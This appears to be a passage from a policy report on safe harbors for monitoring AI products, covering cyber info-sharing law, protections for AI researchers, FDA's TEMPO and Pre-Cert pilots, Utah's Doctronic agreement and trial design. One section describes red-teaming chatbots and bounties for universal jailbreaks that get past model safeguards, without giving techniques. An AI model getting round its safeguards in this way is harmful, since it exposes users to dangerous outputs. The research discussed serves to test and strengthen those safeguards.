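Congress has let the protection lapse, unintentionally creating a test of it. The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses. The latest extension, signed in September 2026, ends on December 11. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

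Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing since the act first expired, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This is one informed person's impression. The lapses are also a weak test of the law's effect, because companies expected Congress to restore the protection and one Senate bill would have made it retroactive. CISA sent out fewer alerts over the same period, which Daniel attributed to staff and budget cuts. Still, his account fits the participation figures, since in both cases organizations' habits and relationships seem to have mattered at least as much as the law.

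### Researchers who test AI models

The protections for security research fit AI only partly. A researcher who asks a chatbot thousands of questions to see whether it will explain how to make a weapon hasn't broken into anything. But the company's terms of service may forbid such questions, and the company can close the researcher's account.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who evaluate AI systems or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses (red teaming). For legal protection, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows ordinary disclosure rules. The technical protection would keep companies from suspending researchers' accounts for such work. Because a company might favor friendly researchers, the paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies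 vouch for applicants, or giving researchers reasons for a suspension and a way to appeal it.

Technical protection is probably more important than legal protection for this kind of research. A lawsuit is expensive and attracts bad publicity, but a company can suspend an account in seconds and may do so automatically, without knowing that it belongs to a researcher.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second proposal from Longpre and colleagues, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a center to pass reports on to every developer that may be affected. The center would help because the same attack often works on several companies' models. The standard form could also record how many attempts a researcher made. One dangerous answer shows that a model can produce it, but the developer also needs to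 know whether it took five attempts or 5,000.

Companies have moved some way toward these proposals, mostly by paying for particular kinds of flaw. When OpenAI started its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' responses unless they directly affected security. In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards on many topics at once, and offered up to $15,000 for each. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated its safeguards against biological weapons, but it required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their findings. Such programs help a company repair its model but add little to public knowledge about how often the safeguards fail.

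The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent outside evaluators, provided the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the model or misuse private data, and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The code is voluntary and covers only the most advanced models, so it wouldn't protect a doctor who wanted to test the CT tool.

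### When AI finds the flaws

The programs described so far assume that people find flaws at a pace others can match, but in 2026 AI systems became much better at finding them. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published in November by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, describes an alarming six-month rise in the number and scale of newly discovered flaws. Security experts called October "Black October."

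Faster discovery of flaws can overwhelm the people who repair them. Suppose the CT company can repair ten flaws a month and receives reports of eight real ones, so it keeps up. If researchers with AI tools start sending 25 a month, 60 flaws will be waiting after four months, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait another six months. The company could then no longer meet the FDA's 60-day condition for every serious flaw. A safe harbor needs either deadlines that depend on how dangerous a flaw is, or a rule that the company must repair the worst flaws first and publish the length of the queue.

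Researchers' deadlines also become harder to meet. Belgian law lets a researcher combine several flaws at one organization in a single report, but requires a separate report for each organization. If an AI tool found the same flaw at 300 Belgian companies, the researcher would have to send 300 short notices within 24 hours of confirming it, and would lose protection for any that were late. It would work better to let the researcher notify the software's maker and the national agency, which could warn the companies.

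Waiting before publication also becomes riskier. A researcher keeps a flaw secret in the hope that nobody else finds it before it is fixed. If criminals can run similar AI tools, the chance that they have found it grows each week, so hospitals need to hear about temporary protections sooner, even if the technical details stay secret.

Daniel told Roll Call that the threat-sharing act's definitions arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that the act should mention distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

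### EPIC's case against limiting liability

The surge in flaws has led to opposing demands in Washington. EPIC opposes a Senate bill, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, which it says would limit major technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, calls the proposal dangerous. AI is exposing weaknesses in old systems faster than before, and he argues that Congress would ease the pressure on companies to fix them when customers most need the repairs.

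Industry groups draw the opposite conclusion from the same events, though they are defending the 2015 act, not answering EPIC directly. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the act before it expires. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, adds that banks, utilities and other industries want its liability protections to last through 2035. The argument for such protection is that a company under attack should warn others immediately, but its lawyers will slow it down if the warning could lead to a lawsuit.

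Both sides can be right because they are talking about different kinds of lawsuits. Suing the hospital for sharing an intruder's address would discourage warnings and do little to make anyone's network safer, but suing it for failing to install a repair it received three months earlier would give it a reason to install the next one. Emissions rose under state immunity for polluters, which supports EPIC's worry about shielding companies from the second kind of suit. In November, the White House task force advised relaxing regulatory penalties for some companies that report flaws and incidents. That is easier to defend, as long as it doesn't also excuse the failures they report.

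EPIC's objection would apply fully to a monitoring safe harbor that gave the CT company immunity merely for accepting researchers' reports, but it is much weaker against a partial shield that depends on finding and repairing faults.

### The closest model for a monitoring safe harbor

The FDA's 2016 guidance is the closest of the three. It offers manufacturers limited relief from regulation, sets deadlines that an outsider could check, and withdraws the relief from manufacturers that miss them. Injured patients keep their right to sue. However, its conditions begin when the company learns of a flaw, so a company doesn't have to measure anything to qualify. A version for the CT tool would start the 30 days when the monthly alarm sounded. It should also replace the FDA's reward, which excuses companies from reporting to the regulator, because the scheme is meant to produce safety data.

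Protection for researchers differs from a monitoring safe harbor because it covers people who didn't make the product and have no duty to monitor it continuously. A disclosure program also produces a list of flaws without a failure rate. Protecting researchers could still be a good condition of a monitoring safe harbor. The CT company could be required to promise not to sue doctors and researchers who test its tool or cut off their access, and to let them publish their results. Many software licenses restrict such tests, and independent results would help a regulator check the company's own figures.

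The 2015 act is the least like a monitoring safe harbor, even though it protects some monitoring. Its participants mostly share information about attackers, can stop at any time, and don't have to show that their own systems are getting safer. Its participation figures suggest that any voluntary registry of AI failures could lose most of its data if one large hospital network left. A regulator should therefore publish how much of the data comes from each of the largest contributors, and recruit replacements before any of them leave.

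## Trials that waive premarket review in return for data

Under its 2016 security guidance, the FDA excuses device makers from filing a report about a product already on sale. Under the newer TEMPO pilot, it excuses some makers from premarket review if they collect data on their patients and apply for authorization later. TEMPO is the closest thing in US medicine to a working monitoring safe harbor, though it has only just begun.

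### The terms of TEMPO

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, sets out the terms. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions, based on whether patients' health measurably improves. A company in TEMPO can offer its device only for care it expects ACCESS to cover. To sell the same device for the same purpose elsewhere, it needs the usual authorization.

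The device must be for outpatients under a clinician's supervision, and the FDA must not already have authorized it for the proposed use. It must also treat or help manage a condition in one of four areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- more advanced ones, namely diabetes, chronic kidney disease and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease
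- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression and anxiety

The FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare. The hypothetical CT tool wouldn't qualify, because a missed bleed can kill and because brain bleeds aren't on the list.

A company can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, the rules for investigational devices (those still under study in people), and the rules on informed consent and ethics boards. But the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a page of answers for applicants, says participants should generally have a compliant quality system and register their devices. Medicare also gives patients some protection by requiring their enhanced consent when a provider uses a TEMPO device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025).

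The FDA asks promising applicants for evidence that their device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients. It also asks for a plan to limit risks and to collect, analyze and report data from real use, with performance goals and a statistical plan for patient outcomes. Applicants propose how often they will report harmful events, new risks and progress, and the FDA suggests every six months.

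The agency expects to admit up to about ten US-based makers in each area, or about 40 in all, but the notice sets no limit on the number of patients. A fault could therefore affect many people before the first six-monthly report, unless the company's plan required it to report serious problems sooner.

Each company must propose a date for submitting its device for ordinary review, using the pilot data and whatever else the FDA needs. Taking part doesn't guarantee authorization.

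### The first participants

The FDA chose Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, for its TEMPO pilot on July 22, 2026. It added Cadence on August 5, according to Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that two mental health companies had joined by August 21.

| Company | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
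| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Gives patients and clinicians glucose data and AI advice, and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians manage patients' blood pressure drugs |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults with depression or anxiety through a phone app, alongside therapy or drugs |

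Limbic's product is the boldest of the four. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute sessions in which a generative AI system conducts the therapy. Clinicians review what was said, receive immediate safety alerts and can take over. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the pilot may provide some of the first systematic data on such a product. (Limbic is based in London, but the FDA counts a maker as US-based if it has a US legal entity and tax number and keeps its device records at a registered US facility.)

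Limbic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* notes that one of Limbic's published papers is a randomized, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents, but the other three companies have published little about how they studied their products. The FDA may have seen more than the public has. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) acknowledges that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot.

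The companies have also excluded some high-risk patients. SonderMind's app, for instance, isn't meant for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, manic episodes or post-traumatic stress disorder, according to MedTech Dive. These exclusions are sensible, but good results in the remaining patients wouldn't show that the app was safe for everyone who might use it after a wider release.

### What happens if the data are bad

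TEMPO offers companies more than a plan for preapproved updates does. They can start treating Medicare patients before review, and Medicare pays for the care. In return, they have a duty to gather data and apply later, though the FDA has mostly described these duties as expectations. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out that the agency hasn't fixed how much evidence it will want or how long its leniency will last, and that it can narrow or withdraw it.

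Newberger (2025), in *You Better Move Fast*, asked what would happen once a company had finished collecting data. Doctors would already be using the device and Medicare would be paying for it, so she thought it would be very odd to make the company seek authorization at that point. The FDA has since confirmed that it expects companies to do so. Refusing authorization would mean taking a familiar service away from patients, and the record of unfinished and failed drug studies suggests that the agency would find this hard.

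Newberger also doubts whether the law allows the FDA to let one company sell a device without authorization while requiring authorization from a competitor outside the pilot. The pilot is hard to reconcile with the FDA's 2025 warning to the wearables company WHOOP that its blood pressure feature needed clearance because there was otherwise no assurance that it was safe and effective. Products for high blood pressure are now eligible for TEMPO. The agency could answer that it looks at safety data before admitting a company, but then the two cases differ in how much evidence it wants, and it hasn't published a standard for that.

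Because the pilot relies on enforcement discretion, a patient harmed by Limbic's voice agent could still sue under state law. Limbic would also have trouble using the defense that succeeded in *Riegel*, since the FDA hasn't approved the agent's design. This is right for a trial of unreviewed products, because the patients taking the risk keep their right to sue.

### Pre-Cert

In 2017 the FDA began a more ambitious trial, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, in which it planned to assess the company instead of each product. A company that showed a good record on matters such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity could release low-risk software without review and riskier software after a shorter review. The company would then monitor the software in use. The FDA chose nine companies to help develop the program, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily.

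Congress hadn't authorized this approach. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned its legal basis in 2018, and the FDA responded by running its tests within the existing De Novo route, so the companies still had to go through ordinary review. The agency concluded in its September 2022 final report that the approach wasn't practical under current law and that a new one would need legislation.

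The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot ended without showing whether well-run companies can safely skip premarket review, because none of them skipped it. The FDA did plan to compare its shorter review with a full review of the same product. That comparison could show whether reviewers reach the same decision with less information, but not how patients would fare.

TEMPO avoids part of Pre-Cert's legal problem by relying on enforcement discretion, which doesn't require a new route to market. But if the pilot succeeds, the FDA will face the problem again, because a permanent program that excused some makers and not their competitors would be much harder to defend as enforcement discretion. Congress would probably have to authorize it.

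### Why the FDA refused the radiology petition

In April 2026, four months after announcing TEMPO, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's request to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, found the refusal notable because the Trump administration had told agencies to remove barriers to health AI. The FDA had to answer the petition within 180 days, or the law would have treated it as granted.

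As safeguards, the request would have required a maker to have one earlier clearance for the same type of device and a plan for monitoring. But the exemption would have been permanent, with no limit on the number of makers and no later application. In TEMPO, the FDA reads each company's plan before admitting the company, excludes serious risks and expects to review the device eventually. The two decisions are consistent if the agency is willing to postpone its review but not to give it up.

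The petition would also have made a poor experiment, because established makers would have skipped review while newcomers went through it. Any later difference in accuracy could have come from the makers' experience rather than from review. Harrison.ai could have proposed a temporary exemption for a random half of the eligible products, which would have answered the question in dispute.

### Utah's agreements

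Utah lets companies test AI under relaxed state rules. A 2024 law created an office that can negotiate with individual companies over "regulatory mitigation", such as lower fines or time to fix a violation before the state penalizes it. The state can still require a company to compensate users, and the company must report incidents that harm them. The first agreement, with ElizaChat, covered a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

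The best-known agreement, announced in January 2026, is with Doctronic, an online medical service. Its AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The program excludes controlled substances, and the AI passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can handle that class alone. Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI.

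Supporters most often quote a result from before the trial, in which Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The four disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 2%. More importantly, choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription. Renewal errors are more likely to involve something that has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or a decline in kidney function, which the AI can miss if the patient doesn't mention it.

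The 250 supervised renewals are a better test because they involve the actual task. But even if doctors find no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Utah therefore needs to keep checking a random sample after the AI starts working alone. It should also follow patients whose renewals the AI refused, since missing a dose of a blood thinner can be as dangerous as taking a drug that is no longer suitable.

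Utah has said it will study safety, how promptly patients get their drugs, whether they keep taking them, patient satisfaction and costs. A fair comparison would need the same figures for patients who renewed prescriptions through their doctors during the same months. The state can't waive federal law, so its agreement would be no defense if the FDA decided the software needed authorization.

### Driverless vehicles

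In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't review the vehicles before sale. Some of these standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to sell a vehicle without mirrors or a steering wheel can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption. The agency can generally exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per maker and attach conditions.

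In 2020 Nuro received the first such exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small delivery vehicle with no seats. The company could deploy up to 5,000 of them over two years if it reported on their operation and consulted the communities where they would run. Nuro deployed far fewer, so the exemption yielded little evidence about rare crashes. In 2025 NHTSA also exempted Zoox's robotaxis, which have no steering wheel or pedals, for demonstrations on public roads.

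Much more data come from a separate 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, whether or not they have an exemption. NHTSA publishes the reports but warns against using them to compare companies, because they don't include the miles driven. The order also depends on honest reporting. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

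The vehicle program is still better than the medical trials in one respect, since outsiders can read individual crash reports within months. A medical regulator could publish similar reports with patients' details removed, and include the number of times the AI was used.

### Generative AI and the choice of products

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI suggests sorting these devices on two scales. One scale measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, to recommending an action, to acting with or without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do.

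A regulator could use the two scales to choose which products to admit to a trial. TEMPO's exclusion of serious risks roughly corresponds to the second scale. Unpacked is near the top of the first because it talks to patients on its own, though a clinician supervises it. Dexcom's program mostly informs people who then decide for themselves. A safety report every six months might be enough for Dexcom but is too slow for a voice agent that could mishandle a suicidal caller, so how quickly companies must report should depend on both scales.

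The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products and discourage investment. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products and wants the federal government and states to run joint trials under relaxed rules, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). A joint trial could fix a weakness of Utah's agreements by settling in advance which federal and state rules apply. Patient groups have asked the FDA for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, MedTech Dive reports.

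### How to run a fair test

A trial of this kind has to test both whether a product helps patients and whether patients do better when makers monitor their products instead of submitting them for review first. The second question matters more for a safe harbor.

The answer to the second question can depend entirely on what the regulator counts. Suppose 20 companies each have a tool as widely used as the CT tool. Ten skip review and are monitored, while the other ten go through a five-month review. In each group, nine tools detect 92% of bleeds and one detects 75%. Review stops the bad tool in its group, and monitoring catches the one in the other group after a month.

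| First year after application | Monitoring without review | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds at the hospitals | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Flagged by a tool | 417,000 | 241,500 |
| Missed by a tool | 37,000 | 21,000 |
| Scanned with no tool in use | 46,000 | 237,500 |

Monitoring led to 175,500 more flags and review led to 16,000 fewer misses, so advocates of either could cite a correct figure, but neither figure measures how many patients were harmed. A miss may be worse than having no tool if radiologists leave unflagged scans until last. The regulator should therefore choose a measure such as deaths or disability after a late reading, count from the day of application so that the count reflects delays, and publish its choice before the trial begins.

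Such a trial also needs a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people join a blood pressure program with an average reading of 150, and six months later the average is 142. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because people tend to join when their readings are unusually high. If the average for similar patients using an authorized product fell to 143, the program's advantage is only one point. The fairest way to compare waiving review with requiring it is to randomly assign half of the eligible products to go through review first, and monitor both halves in the same way.

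The number of products in a trial limits what anyone can learn from it. Suppose that detection rates typically vary by three percentage points from one tool to another. With ten reviewed tools and ten exempt ones, the 95% interval for the average difference between the groups is about 2.8 points either way, however many scans each tool reads. Dangerous products are even harder to count. If one unreviewed product in 20 had a dangerous flaw that review would have caught, a pilot with four products would have an 81% chance of including none of them. With ten products the chance would be 60%, and with 40 it would be 13%. A small pilot can therefore look safe when a general exemption would not be, especially if the regulator has picked the most promising applicants.

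Staggered entry helps investigators test whether a product works. The CT tool could start in 50 randomly chosen hospitals and add another 50 every three months. In each period, investigators could compare how quickly patients with bleeds got treatment at hospitals with and without the tool. All 200 hospitals would have it within nine months, which makes it easier to persuade them to wait. A serious fault in the first three months would affect only a quarter of them.

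Someone other than the maker should analyze the data and count every patient who started, including those who dropped out. People who find an AI therapist useless are likely to stop calling, so the average score of those who remain will overstate how well it works. The regulator should also publish results for products that fail or leave the trial, because publishing only the successes would make monitoring look better than it is.

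### Checking the trials

None of the programs meets all of these conditions. The radiology petition is in the table as Harrison.ai proposed it.

| | Measures fixed beforehand | Comparison with reviewed products or usual practice | Staggered entry | Independent analysis | Failures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | Partly: each maker proposes its own goals | Not required | Few makers at first, but no random order | FDA will review the data | Not promised by product |
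| Pre-Cert | Partly: still in development when it ended | Planned for review decisions, not patients | Nine companies, all still under review | By the FDA | Final report, but no results for unreviewed products |
| Utah and Doctronic | Partly: topics and 250 supervised renewals | Doctors check early renewals | By class of drug | State office evaluates | Up to the state |
| Radiology petition | Each maker's own plan | None | None | None required | Some disclosure by makers |
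| Vehicle exemptions | Reporting terms, but no common test of success | None required | Limit on vehicles | NHTSA reviews the reports | Crash reports, without miles driven |

TEMPO would be the easiest to improve, because Medicare already collects much of what a fair comparison needs. ACCESS providers generally have to use devices that are either authorized or in the TEMPO pilot, so some patients with the same conditions, under the same payment rules, should be using reviewed products or none. Medicare also plans to publish each provider's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were. Limbic set up its own medical group to treat ACCESS patients, so that group's results may come close to a public score for Limbic's product. A provider that uses several devices will have only one combined score.

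The FDA could ask Medicare to record which device and software version each patient used, and have outside researchers compare the groups. Patients wouldn't be assigned at random, so researchers would have to adjust for differences in age, illness and other treatment. They would also have to watch for companies that enroll the patients most likely to improve, since ACCESS pays for improvement. The FDA is still choosing participants, so it could make these records a condition for the remaining places and admit some new companies in random order.
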